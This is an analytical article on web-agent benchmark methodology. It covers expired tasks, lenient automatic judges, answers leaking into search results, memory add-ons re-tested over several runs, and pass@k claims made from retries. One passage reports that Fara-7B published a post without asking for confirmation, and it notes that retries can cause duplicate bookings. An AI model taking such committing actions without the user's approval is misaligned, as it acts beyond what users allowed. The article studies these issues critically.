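Emergence changed the tasks, the rules and the judge at once, so the drop from 87% to 68.6% does not show how much OpenAI's score was inflated, though Emergence presents the drop as a demonstration of more rigorous evaluation.

Grading could account for much of the gap. OpenAI used WebVoyager's automatic judging method with GPT-4o. Xue and colleagues found that this method agreed with people on only 76.7% of Operator's attempts at Online-Mind2Web, and that it often passed failures because it relied on false statements in the agents' final answers. If OpenAI's judge had passed every success and 45% of failures, a true success rate of 76% would have appeared as 87%, 11 points too high. The 45% is the lowest such error rate that *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives for the WebVoyager judge, but it comes from other attempts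 and may not have been the same here.

Harder tasks could account for a similar amount. If Operator had passed all of the easy tasks that made up about 15% of WebVoyager, deleting them would have lowered its score by only about 2 points, while replacing them with tasks it failed would have lowered it by 15. The actual effect is presumably somewhere in between. Requiring a particular website would lower the score further by removing the Google shortcut.

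Some changes favoured Operator. Emergence let a person solve CAPTCHAs on sites the task needed, and allowed retries when the fault was clearly external. If OpenAI counted such attempts as failures, the other changes must account for more than the full 18.4-point gap.

The model may also have changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* reports that OpenAI later replaced Operator's original model, built on GPT-4o, with one built on o3. Emergence does not state which version it tested. The newer version did better on other browser benchmarks, so the upgrade is unlikely to explain a lower score.

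Emergence also has a commercial interest, since it developed Agent-E. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to dismiss the audit, because anyone can read the WebVoyager tasks and see that the dates have passed. The 68.6% is harder to check. Two researchers reviewed each task and agreed 95.9% of the time. Resolving their roughly 22 disagreements across 535 tasks differently would change the score by at most about 4 points. But Emergence reports no repeat runs and tested only Operator, whose scores ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

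With little extra work, Emergence could have measured the judge's effect on its recorded attempts by also grading them with GPT-4o and comparing that score with the human score. Running Operator on the original tasks with human graders would have helped to isolate the effect of the new tasks.

### How quickly tasks expire

Like WebVoyager, Mind2Web has decayed. Before building Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions, far more than the 12% that WebCanvas reported had expired within a year.

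The time between the checks explains only part of the difference. *WebForge* describes Mind2Web's decay over two years, and losing 12% a year would remove 23% of tasks in that time, not 47%. The 47% also includes outdated reference solutions, which are recorded sequences of actions. If a shop moves its search box, the recording no longer works, but a person or an agent can still buy the product. The share of tasks that had become impossible was therefore probably well below 47%.

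Even at the lower rate, if nobody repaired a live benchmark, an agent that consistently completed 87% of the working tasks would score 77% after one year and 67% after two.

Xue and colleagues assembled their 300 tasks from 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a live version of Mind2Web and 75 new ones. They excluded ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection, and promised to replace expired tasks with ones of similar difficulty. They told agents not to use Google Search.

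The new tasks were harder, which probably explains much of Operator's drop from 87% to 61%. On the 83 easiest tasks, which take a person no more than five steps, Operator succeeded 83.1% of the time. That is close to its WebVoyager score, and OpenAI described most WebVoyager tasks as "relatively simple".

Replacing tasks keeps a benchmark usable but makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Emergence suggests removing impossible tasks and recalculating all earlier scores. This would be fairer, but it only works if every team has published its result for each task.

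### Answers that leak into search results

A benchmark can also get easier over time, because once someone posts its questions and answers online, an agent with a search tool can look up an answer instead of working it out. *Emergence WebVoyager* lists this problem among the threats to benchmarks, citing a 2025 paper by Ziwen Han and colleagues, *Search-time data contamination*.

Answers that leak into training data affect only models trained after the leak, but answers that leak into search results can help older models too. An unchanged agent might score higher when rerun a year later because a search engine has indexed the answers. Expired tasks lower scores over the same period, so a benchmark may have changed even if its scores are stable.

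OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* shows one way to deal with leaks. For BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, OpenAI blocked websites that contained the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 82.7%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5.2, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 later and with a longer blocklist. The company notes that the scores also reflect changes in its search system and the "state of the internet". If the longer blocklist had any effect, it should have made the test harder for GPT-5.4, but a blocklist can only exclude leaks that somebody has found. OpenAI gives no score without the blocklist, so we don't know how much the leaks matter.

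Leaks matter more for tasks with permanent answers than for tasks whose answers change daily or that require the agent to do something on a website rather than report a fact. For one of the tasks that Emergence added, the agent has to find an earnings target in an old Adobe press release and can start from any search engine. That task will never expire, but anyone could publish its answer.

The *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, run by the Ohio State University NLP group behind the benchmark, links to human verdicts for each task, and Browser Use has uploaded its prompts, results and judgments. These files let outsiders check the scores, but an agent could also find any answers they contain. *WebForge* avoids part of this problem by generating artificial websites and encrypting their data. On the live web, an evaluator can at least search the trajectories for visits to pages that discuss the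 benchmark.

### Online-Mind2Web scores in late 2026

Operator's 61.3% led the first human-graded results on Online-Mind2Web, but by 2026 the best agents had nearly exhausted the benchmark. These are some of the published scores:

| Agent | Score | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.67% | People |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own automatic judge |
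| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | Not disclosed by OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90.2% | Yutori, following the official guidelines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | A custom automatic judge |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | People |

The two highest scores appear in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. The company became the benchmark's official human grader in July 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*. More than one person reviews each attempt, and a quality check follows. Developers pay $3,500 to have all 300 attempts graded, so Careerflow is paid by the company whose agent it grades, though the fee is the same whatever the result.

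Hark leads Yutori by one task, 293 to 292. A single run's score at this level has a standard deviation of up to 0.9 points, or nearly three tasks, so these scores can't show which agent is better.

Changing the grader can change a score by much more than that. An earlier version of Navigator scored 78.7% with human graders but 64.7% with WebJudge, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a third-party list of results. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reported both kinds of evaluation.

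Yutori also measured 94.5% for Navigator n1.5 in its own evaluation, before outside graders gave it 97.3%. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) marks several rival scores, including GPT-5.4's, as potentially not comparable. An agent's score also sometimes differs between lists. Steel.dev gives an agent from TinyFish 90%, while a Browser Use post gives it 81%.

The task list seems to have changed too. The original benchmark had 74 hard tasks, and Gemini's 55.4% on hard tasks matches 41 successes out of 74. Navigator n1.5's 96.1% matches 73 out of 76, but no whole number out of 74. Hark's percentage for medium tasks fits 141 tasks rather than the original 143. The benchmark's maintainers may have replaced a few tasks or relabelled their difficulty. A change this small cannot explain the 28 points between Gemini and Navigator n1.5, but it could easily decide a one-task lead.

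The scaffold also affects the score. On a separate leaderboard at Princeton University, *Online Mind2Web*, GPT-5 has the top score of 42.33% in an early scaffold called SeeAct, but scored 32.00% in another. The leaderboard lists one run per agent, and its maintainers have stopped adding new models, so its low scores reflect older agents as well as a different setup.

Among the highest-scoring agents, the remaining failures may be due more to the tasks than to the agents. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, attributes Browser Use's few failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that have changed. Yet Careerflow describes another agent, Blink, whose developer reports a perfect score. Both could be true if the maintainers replaced broken tasks between the two tests, or if the judges treated broken tasks differently. Under WebJudge's instructions,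 for example, an attempt counts as a success if the agent searched correctly but the site had no matching results. A stricter judge would fail the same attempt, and a few such decisions matter when a score of 97% means only nine failures.

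## Memory add-ons for web agents, re-tested over three runs

Even with working tasks and an accurate judge, a developer can mistake a lucky run or a larger budget for a better agent. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) checked for both problems in three published methods that let web agents learn as they work. They mainly used WebArena, which runs tasks on hosted copies of websites and grades the results with programs. Their findings are therefore evidence about web agents, but not about the live web. Yang and colleagues compared two of the same methods with PACMEM on the live web.

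### What the add-ons do

A plain web agent starts every task from scratch. The three add-ons carry something over from earlier tasks:

- Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns attempts that a judge model marks as successful into written routines, such as how to find a place by name on a map site. The scaffold adds these routines to the agent's instructions for later tasks.
- Agent Skill Induction (ASI) writes the routines as short Python functions, which the agent can call as single actions. One function might type a query into a search box and press Enter. ASI tests new functions by repeating the task with them, and stores them if the judge marks the attempt as successful.
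- ReasoningBank writes short lessons from both successes and failures, then retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task.

The papers introducing the three add-ons all reported large gains on WebArena. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao et al., 2024) reported a success rate of 35.5%, against 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no human-written help for these sites. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi et al., 2025) reported 40.4% for ASI and 32.7% for a plain agent. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) reported gains of 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points with three different models.

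Most of these gains are too large for ordinary run-to-run variance to explain, even if every score came from a single run. If task outcomes are independent, the difference between two single runs on a benchmark of this size has a standard deviation of at most 2.7 points.

The add-ons also use more tokens, which makes them cost more to run. They use some to write and check lessons, and more to reread the stored material at every step. A plain agent might also have improved if it had used as many tokens.

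### A plain agent with a comparable budget

Hajimiri and colleagues gave a plain agent up to 15 steps per task, while the agents with add-ons had their usual 10. They also pruned duplicate text from the plain agent's page descriptions, which saved tokens. They tested three models on four WebArena sites: a shop (187 tasks), a discussion forum modelled on Reddit (106), the shop's administration panel (182) and the software-development site GitLab (180). Every combination ran three times. The table gives average success rates, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets:

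| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% (74) | 32.7% (90) | 42.1% (96) |
| AWM | 39.3% (99) | 27.0% (89) | 38.0% (115) |
| ASI | 41.0% (107) | 29.0% (100) | 40.2% (126) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83) | 24.6% (81) | 37.0% (102) |

The plain agent had the highest average with every model. Its 3.8-point lead over ASI with Gemini is about six times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the budgets match only roughly. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used more tokens than AWM and ReasoningBank.

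The administration panel shows how comparing agents with unequal token use can mislead, even when scores vary little between runs. With Gemini and a limit of 10 steps, ASI scored 52.7% and an unpruned plain agent scored 48.7%, with standard deviations over three runs of 1.1 and 0.3 points. A developer could have fairly reported that ASI beat a plain agent with the same step limit. But ASI used about 139,000 tokens per task, compared with 104,000 for the plain agent. With 15 steps, the unpruned plain agent scored 57.1% using 120,000 tokens, which is a higher score than ASI's for fewer tokens. More runs at 10 steps would only have confirmed ASI's 4-point lead, without correcting for the difference in token use.

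Hajimiri and colleagues also tested the add-ons with a 15-step limit, using Qwen on three of the sites, and raised the plain agent's limit to 20. The plain agent averaged 48.6% and ASI, the best of the add-ons, averaged 47.4%. Their results also allow a comparison at 15 steps each, where the plain agent and ASI each succeeded in 676 of 1,425 attempts, though ASI used 56% more tokens.

Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models no longer need the help these add-ons provide, which may be part of the explanation. But *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) also re-tested ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the original paper. It found a gain of 2.0 points, while Ouyang and colleagues had reported 7.2. Ye and colleagues used a different scaffold and included the map site, which the original test left out, so the setup seems to matter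 as well as the model.

Memory may be more useful on other tasks. WebArena's tasks seldom depend on information from earlier ones, and Hajimiri and colleagues caution that the add-ons could do better on benchmarks whose tasks do. In *Memory Tax* (2026), ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 52.2% to 62.7% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, but on WebShop, a simulated shop, it lowered the score from 45.9 to 34.3 while using about four times as many tokens.

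### A winner that depends on the run

On the shopping site, noise was enough to change the result. With Gemini and 10 steps each, the plain agent averaged 45.8%, ReasoningBank 45.5% and ASI 44.7%, with standard deviations of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2 points. These are the numbers of tasks each agent completed out of 187, sorted from its worst run to its best:

| Agent, 10 steps | Worst run | Middle run | Best run |
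|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| ReasoningBank | 83 | 84 | 88 |
| ASI | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| AWM | 73 | 77 | 81 |

(Hajimiri and colleagues list every run for the add-ons but not for this version of the plain agent. Its three totals are the only whole numbers that fit its published average and standard deviation.)

Three runs each of the plain agent and ASI give nine possible pairs. The plain agent wins five and ASI wins four. A developer who ran each agent once could therefore have found ASI ahead by one task or behind by eight (4.3 points). Against ReasoningBank, the plain agent wins five pairs, loses two and ties two. It wins all nine against AWM, whose best run scored below the plain agent's worst.

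If the true gap between ASI and the plain agent is the observed 1.1 points, an evaluator would need about 30 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For most purposes, knowing that the gap is small is enough.

The ranking of the two agents can reverse between runs even when the plain agent has 15 steps. With that limit, the plain agent completed 86, 89 and 93 shopping tasks in its three runs, and its worst run was below ReasoningBank's best. Both of those runs are labelled "run c" in the published results, so a reader who saw only that pair would conclude that memory helps.

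Hajimiri and colleagues occasionally read too much into small gaps themselves. On the forum, the pruned plain agent scored 47.2% with 10 steps and AWM scored 47.5%, a difference of one success in 318 attempts. They write that this gap "might seem to justify augmentation", and then describe how extra steps close it. The plain agent gained that one success at 15 steps, which is no evidence that the extra steps helped, although its score rose further at 20 and 25 steps.

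ReasoningBank ran in its own scaffold at a temperature of 0.7, while the other agents shared a scaffold and ran at 0. The difference between its results and the plain agent's may therefore come partly from the scaffold or the temperature. Running ReasoningBank's scaffold with the memory switched off would have separated these effects from the effect of the memory.

### Any-of-3 and All-of-3

Hajimiri and colleagues also counted the shopping tasks that each agent completed in at least one of its three runs (Any-of-3) and in all three (All-of-3). The 15-step plain agent with Gemini scored 54.0% on Any-of-3 and 42.3% on All-of-3, with an average of 47.8%. It therefore passed 22 of the 187 tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

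These are the standard estimates of pass@3 and pass^3. Hajimiri and colleagues call them bounds on the agent's hidden capability, but a fourth run could raise the first figure and lower the second.

Any-of-3 also hides most of the difference between the agents. ReasoningBank completed 100 tasks at least once and the 15-step plain agent completed 101, although the plain agent's average was 2.3 points higher.

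For an agent that learns, Any-of-3 can overstate a user's chance of at least one success in three tries at a task, and All-of-3 can understate the chance of three successes. Both scores combine attempts from three separate runs, and the agent builds up a different memory in each. A user has only one copy of the agent, with one memory. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent learns a bad lesson that makes it fail a certain task every time, and that in the other half it always succeeds. Across three separate runs, the chance of at least one success is 87.5% and the chance of three successes is 12.5%. For the user, both chances are 50%, assuming the agent learns nothing useful from its first failure.

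For a similar reason, Ye and colleagues chose not to report pass@3 and pass^3 for learning agents. Measuring them properly would mean trying every task three times in each of three runs, at nine times the cost of a single run. At their price of about $25 for one WebArena run of a plain agent, that is roughly $225 per configuration.

### Agents that learn during a run

When an agent carries memory between tasks, one accident can affect many results. In a task from Ye and colleagues, the agent had to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map site did not show a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance from coordinates in the web address, multiplied it by about 1.3 and correctly answered yes. It then stored a lesson recommending this method. The earlier such a lesson entered its memory, the more often the agent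 used it later, including on tasks where the estimate was not good enough.

Memory that carries lessons from one task to the next breaks the usual variance formula's assumption that tasks are independent. Suppose the standard deviation across runs would be 1.5 points on the 187 shopping tasks if attempts were independent. Now suppose the agent learns a useful lesson early in half of its runs, and the lesson raises its chance of success on 50 later tasks by 20 points. Those runs would gain ten successes on average, and the standard deviation would roughly double, to about 3.1 points.

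The evidence that memory adds variance is mixed. Ye and colleagues compared AWM and ReasoningBank with a plain agent on 12 groups of tasks, and the standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 of 24 cases. But each standard deviation came from three runs, and both add-ons were compared with the same plain agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard deviation was higher with memory in only 5 of 12 cases. In Hajimiri and colleagues' WebArena results, the standard deviation was higher with an add-on in 22 of 36 cases and equal in one.

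Task order had a clearer effect. WebArena's default order puts many easy tasks first, which gives an agent that learns as it goes an easier start. In Ye and colleagues' test, ReasoningBank scored 56.3% in that order, 1.5 points above the plain agent's 54.8%. In two random orders it scored 49.8% and 50.7%, an average of 4.5 points below the plain agent. Order mattered much less for ReasoningBank on a related benchmark with more visual tasks, where it stayed slightly ahead of the plain agent.

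Even the gain in the default task order may be noise. It was 1.4 points after six runs of each agent, and a difference that large would arise about 7% of the time if memory had no effect. More runs in the default order would measure the gain more precisely but would not reveal the loss in other orders. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that, for agents on ALFWorld, changing the task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 from the model's sampling. Hajimiri and colleagues do not report results for shuffled tasks, so their three runs may understate how much the add-ons' scores can vary.

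Faulty judging can also put bad lessons into memory. On the shopping site with Gemini, about half of the attempts that AWM turned into routines had failed. But better judging alone seems unlikely to fix these methods. Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's score changed little when they varied the judge's accuracy between 70% and 90%. Ye and colleagues supplied the correct verdicts and still found no consistent gain.

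A browser crash causes a similar problem. If a plain agent's browser crashes during task 40, the evaluator can repeat that task later and replace the result. But a learning agent will have attempted the later tasks without whatever it would have learned from task 40, so a proper repair means repeating those tasks too. Hajimiri and colleagues avoided this by repeating crashed tasks immediately, but that works only if the evaluator notices the crash in time.

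Learning agents must also attempt tasks one after another, whereas a plain agent can attempt many at once. An evaluator can still start several complete runs side by side, each with its own memory, but each run takes longer, leaving more time for live web pages to change between the first task and the last.

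## Fara-7B and Surfer 2: several attempts reported as headroom

Extra attempts can raise an agent's score far more than extra steps. The developers of Fara-7B (Microsoft) and Surfer 2 (H Company) published scores for several attempts at each task alongside the usual single-attempt scores. Microsoft used the multi-attempt scores to estimate what further training might achieve, and H Company used them to claim that its agent outperforms people.

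### Which failures get another attempt

Fara-7B operates a browser from screenshots and is small enough to run on a user's device. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) tested it on four live-web benchmarks, running each three times and averaging the scores. They removed about 48 WebVoyager tasks that had become impossible and updated the dates in another 50. *RMSWeb* (2026) reports that this left 595 tasks; its own version of the benchmark has 588.

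If a dropped connection or a page timeout ended an attempt, the researchers restarted it in a fresh browser, up to five times. They never repeated an attempt that the agent had completed, even if the answer was wrong, and they counted an attempt that used all 100 steps as completed. They applied the same rules to every agent in the comparison. Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager, and an agent built on GPT-5 scored 90.6%.

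Retrying after an error is very different from giving the agent a second chance. Suppose errors interrupt 10% of attempts at a task, and the agent succeeds in 60% of the attempts that run to the end:

| Retry rule | Chance that the task counts as a success |
|---|---|
| No retries | 54% |
| Up to five retries, only after an environment error | 60% |
| Up to five retries after any failure | 99% |

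Retrying only after errors gives the agent's success rate when the websites work, but retrying after any failure gives pass@6, even if the developer calls it pass@1. Retrying after any failure also requires someone to tell the agent that its answer was wrong, which a user wouldn't know.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured the effect of such a rule on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. They told agents when they had failed, without saying why, and allowed up to five retries. The success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 50.8% to 62.3% for Kimi 2.5. They labelled these results as retries, but a paper that left out the rule could present the same gains as improvements in the agent.

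Even a rule that allows restarts only after errors can raise an agent's score slightly, because longer attempts are more likely to hit an error, and Awadallah and colleagues found that they also succeed less often. Suppose an agent would succeed in 60% of attempts without interruptions, and errors interrupt 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded and 20% of those that would have failed. Restarting the interrupted attempts raises the score to 64%, because a larger share of the failures get another chance.

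Retries probably raise success rates noticeably on live websites. The system that generated Fara-7B's training data had a 49% success rate on WebVoyager without retries after errors and 53% with them, though chance could explain the gap if each figure came from one run.

### Fara-7B's pass@k curve

Awadallah and colleagues calculated pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 from their three runs and plotted each against its cost. An average WebVoyager attempt cost 2.5 cents with Fara-7B and 31.6 cents with the GPT-5 agent, so three attempts with Fara-7B cost about a quarter as much as one with the GPT-5 agent.

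The Fara-7B paper acknowledges that pass@k is "not representative of a real system" but treats it as an important measure of headroom, meaning the room for improvement through further training. It suggests, for example, that established training methods might raise Fara-7B to 90% on WebVoyager. The reasoning is that a model that succeeds occasionally can already produce the right actions, and reinforcement learning can make those actions more likely by rewarding successful attempts. If the model never succeeds at a task, this kind of training has nothing to reward.

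To achieve the pass@3 score in a real system, a developer would need a way to pick out the successful attempt. The automatic verifiers Microsoft built to filter its training data cost about 2 cents per attempt when run on o4-mini. Three attempts with three checks would therefore cost about 13.5 cents, less than half the price of one GPT-5 attempt.

The verifiers' accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. They agreed with people 83.3% of the time, accepting 16.7% of failures and rejecting 18.4% of successes. Suppose Fara-7B has a 50% chance of success on a task, and the system returns the first of three attempts that the verifiers accept, or the last one if they accept none. If errors are independent, the user gets a correct result 74% of the time, which is well above 50% but below the pass@3 score of 87.5%.

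The starting figure of 73.5% was also too high. Browserbase, which hosted the browsers for Microsoft's tests, ran Fara-7B on the same WebVoyager tasks, and human graders found a success rate of 62%. They graded new attempts rather than the original ones, but an 11.5-point gap on about 595 tasks is far too large to be chance. If the true rate was 62%, the automatic judge must have passed at least 30% of the failed attempts.

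A lenient judge inflates pass@3 more than pass@1, so part of the apparent headroom may be judging errors, which training would not turn into real successes.

### Whether training reaches the headroom

Microsoft's later models improved by about as much as Awadallah and colleagues had suggested. According to *Fara-1.5* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model gained 13.1 points on WebVoyager, which puts it at 86.6%, and a 27-billion-parameter model reached 89.3%. But these models were larger and had new training data, so their scores don't show that Fara-7B could have reached 90%.

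Results on Online-Mind2Web suggest that one agent's pass@k score is not a ceiling for models of similar size either. *MolmoWeb* (2026), which makes the same argument about headroom, reports that its 8-billion-parameter agent scored 35.3% in one attempt and 60.5% on pass@4. Fara-1.5, a different agent with 9 billion parameters, scored 63.4% in a single attempt, above that pass@4 score and up from Fara-7B's 34.1%.

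*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares a Qwen model's results before and after reinforcement learning. The test set was 507 tasks in five simulated business settings, such as retail and banking support. Training raised the average success rate by 3.9 to 14.5 points, depending on the setting. On pass@5, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and on pass@20 they were almost the same. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes.

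The headroom argument predicts this result. But Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" what a model can achieve after training. Their results are consistent with both the argument and the warning. A gap between pass@1 and pass@20 shows that the model has occasional successes to build on. It doesn't show how many of them training will make routine, or whether training will also teach the model to do new tasks.

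Training can also remove some of those occasional successes. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes how, on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, a trained model can beat the original on pass@1 while the original scores higher when both get a very large number of attempts.

### Ten attempts against a human score

Surfer 2 combines several models to operate browsers, desktops and phones. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, state in their abstract that with multiple attempts it "exceeds human performance on all benchmarks". The abstract does not give the number of attempts, which differs between benchmarks:

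| Benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 97.1% | 100% with ten |
| WebArena | 69.6% | 84.9% with ten |
| OSWorld | 60.1% | 72.0% with five, 77.0% with ten |
| AndroidWorld | 87.1% | 93.1% with three |

The human score on OSWorld is 72.4%. Surfer 2 scored 12 points lower with one attempt, slightly lower with five, and higher, at 77.0%, with ten. Andreux and colleagues do not say how many attempts the people had. If they had one, the comparison gives the agent ten chances at each task and a person one. With nine more tries, people would match the agent's score by solving just one in six of the tasks they had failed. In the paper's introduction, Andreux and colleagues write that Surfer 2 surpasses the human baseline on OSWorld, without mentioning that it needed ten attempts.

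Another agent shows how much a pass@10 of this size can hide. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Agent S3, running on GPT-5, had a pass@10 of about 78% on OSWorld but succeeded in all ten attempts on only about 36% of tasks. Andreux and colleagues do not report pass^k for Surfer 2. (By 2026, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note, some newer agents could solve more OSWorld tasks than the human baseline.)

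Judge errors also weaken the perfect score on WebVoyager as evidence of what Surfer 2 can do. Surfer 2 scored 97.1% in a single run, failing about 17 of the 590 tasks. Andreux and colleagues estimate that language-model judges err 5 to 10% of the time. If their judge had an independent 10% chance of passing each failed attempt, a task that the agent could not do would still have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

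Andreux and colleagues put the cost of the planning component alone at $1 to $5 for a complex task, so planning for ten attempts could cost $10 to $50. For WebArena, they say that extra attempts mainly reveal what the agent can do and do not make a single run more reliable, a caveat that would also have improved the claim about human performance.

H Company had made a similar comparison for an earlier agent. *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (2025) reports that the agent scored 92.2% on WebVoyager after ten attempts and beat Operator and Google's Mariner after five. But Surfer-H had a validator, a model that checks answers. If the validator alone decides when to try again, and the user receives one final answer, 92.2% is a legitimate pass@1 for a system that makes up to ten attempts internally. The developer should then compare the system's full cost with that of its rivals, and check that the validator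 and the benchmark judge do not miss the same errors.

### Two agents with opposite strengths

Suppose Agent A always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40, while Agent B has a 50% chance of success on every task. Their expected scores are:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 60% | 75% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 97% |
| pass^2 | 60% | 25% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 3% |

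Agent A is better if each task gets one attempt, but Agent B overtakes it on pass@2. On pass^5, Agent A appears twenty times better, although it completes only ten more tasks than Agent B in an average run.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) interprets a large gap between pass@k and pass^k as a sign that an agent can complete a task sometimes but not consistently. That interpretation fits Agents A and B. With five attempts, the gap is zero for Agent A and 94 points for Agent B, so publishing both measures would show a difference that neither shows alone.

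Dragoi and colleagues use a nearly identical example to introduce Cover@τ, the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Agent A's Cover@τ is 60% for every τ above zero, while Agent B's is 100% for τ up to one half and zero beyond that.

They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights

k(1 − τ)^(k − 1)

When k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. As k grows, low thresholds get more of the weight. With k = 10, thresholds below 20% carry 89% of it, so pass@10 mostly measures how many tasks the agent can do at least occasionally. By the same argument, pass^k is a weighted average with the mirror-image weights kτ^(k − 1). With k = 10, thresholds above 80% carry 89% of the weight, so pass^10 mostly measures how many tasks the agent almost never fails.

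### When extra attempts help a user

Agent B is the better choice for someone who can recognise a success and loses nothing from a failure. If a perfect checker stopped each task at the first success, with a limit of five attempts, Agent B would complete 97 of the 100 tasks and average 1.9 attempts per task. Agent A would complete 60 and average 2.6, because it would use all five attempts on each of the 40 tasks it can't do. Under these conditions, pass@5 describes a real service, provided that the developer states the limit and the cost.

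*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point, recommending pass@k where a person can choose the best of several outputs, as in writing code or generating ideas. Some web tasks also suit pass@k. If an agent has to find a three-bedroom flat within a budget, the user can check a listing in a minute. But if it has to find the cheapest flight, five attempts may return five different prices, and the lowest could be for the wrong date or leave out a fee. Checking that no cheaper flight exists would mean repeating the search. A user who picked one of Agent B's five attempts at random would be right half the time, the same as with a single attempt.

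Retries also have to be harmless. If Agent B made five separate attempts to book a table on a real website, there would be an 81% chance of two or more bookings, and the website would keep them all. A sandboxed benchmark avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues, for instance, reset their business software before each attempt and check many of the results directly in its database.

Awadallah and colleagues reduced this risk by training Fara-7B to stop before any step that commits the user, such as a purchase. In a test on imitation websites, it stopped in time on 19 of 23 tasks. On one of the other four, it published a post without asking for confirmation, so five attempts might have published five posts. Retries after environment errors carry the same risk, because starting a new browser doesn't cancel an order the agent submitted just before the connection dropped.

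Evaluators should also fix the number of attempts in advance. On OSWorld, Surfer 2 scored below the human figure with five attempts and above it with ten.

### Lucky guesses and large k

Agent B might have no skill. If all 100 tasks were yes-or-no questions, an agent that flipped a coin would get the same scores, including 97% on pass@5. For any task on which an agent has some chance of success, however small, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Dragoi and colleagues found that an untrained model, given 8,192 attempts at each problem, reached 100% on a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers in total.

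Researchers who train reasoning models have defended pass@k against this objection. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses eight attempts to test whether a model can produce a correct line of reasoning at all, even if it is not the most likely one. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that a very large k rewards repeated guessing and recommends 2 to 32 attempts.

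Whether 32 attempts is a moderate number depends on how easy the answers are to guess. Someone guessing at random among 30 answers would have a 24% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts and a 66% chance in 32. A lucky guess is much less likely on a task that requires a particular sequence of actions on a website, and more likely on one that asks which of two products is cheaper.

A measure called CoT-Pass@k counts a correct answer only if a language model also approves the reasoning behind it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited the measure on mathematics problems and found that its scores were nearly the same as ordinary pass@k scores. Language models are weak at finding errors in individual steps, and they tend to accept reasoning that only looks valid.

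For web agents, a simpler remedy is to report how many attempts succeeded on each task. Pass@10 counts a task the same whether the agent solved it once in ten attempts or nine times, but only the single success looks like a possible guess.

### The same scrutiny for pass^k

Critics of pass@k often recommend pass^k instead. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) calls pass@k "dangerously misleading" for agents that work unsupervised, and says empirical testing shows an agent might score 97% on pass@3 but only about 34% on pass^3. The formulas give these same figures for a single task with a 70% success rate, a hypothetical example used in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. Measured declines are usually smaller because tasks differ in difficulty. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 57.6% and had a pass^3 of 45.4%.

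On an individual task, though, pass^k falls very fast as k grows. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a pass^10 of about 60%, and it would have to succeed about 99% of the time to reach a pass^10 of 90%. Pass^k matters more to a company that handles the same request all day than to someone who makes it once.

Pass^k can also make an agent look more dependable than it is. Given ten different tasks chosen at random from a large collection of the same kind, Agent A would complete all ten only 0.6% of the time, even though its pass^10 is 60%. Pass^10 measures repeated attempts at the same task, and Agent A fails only on tasks that it never completes.

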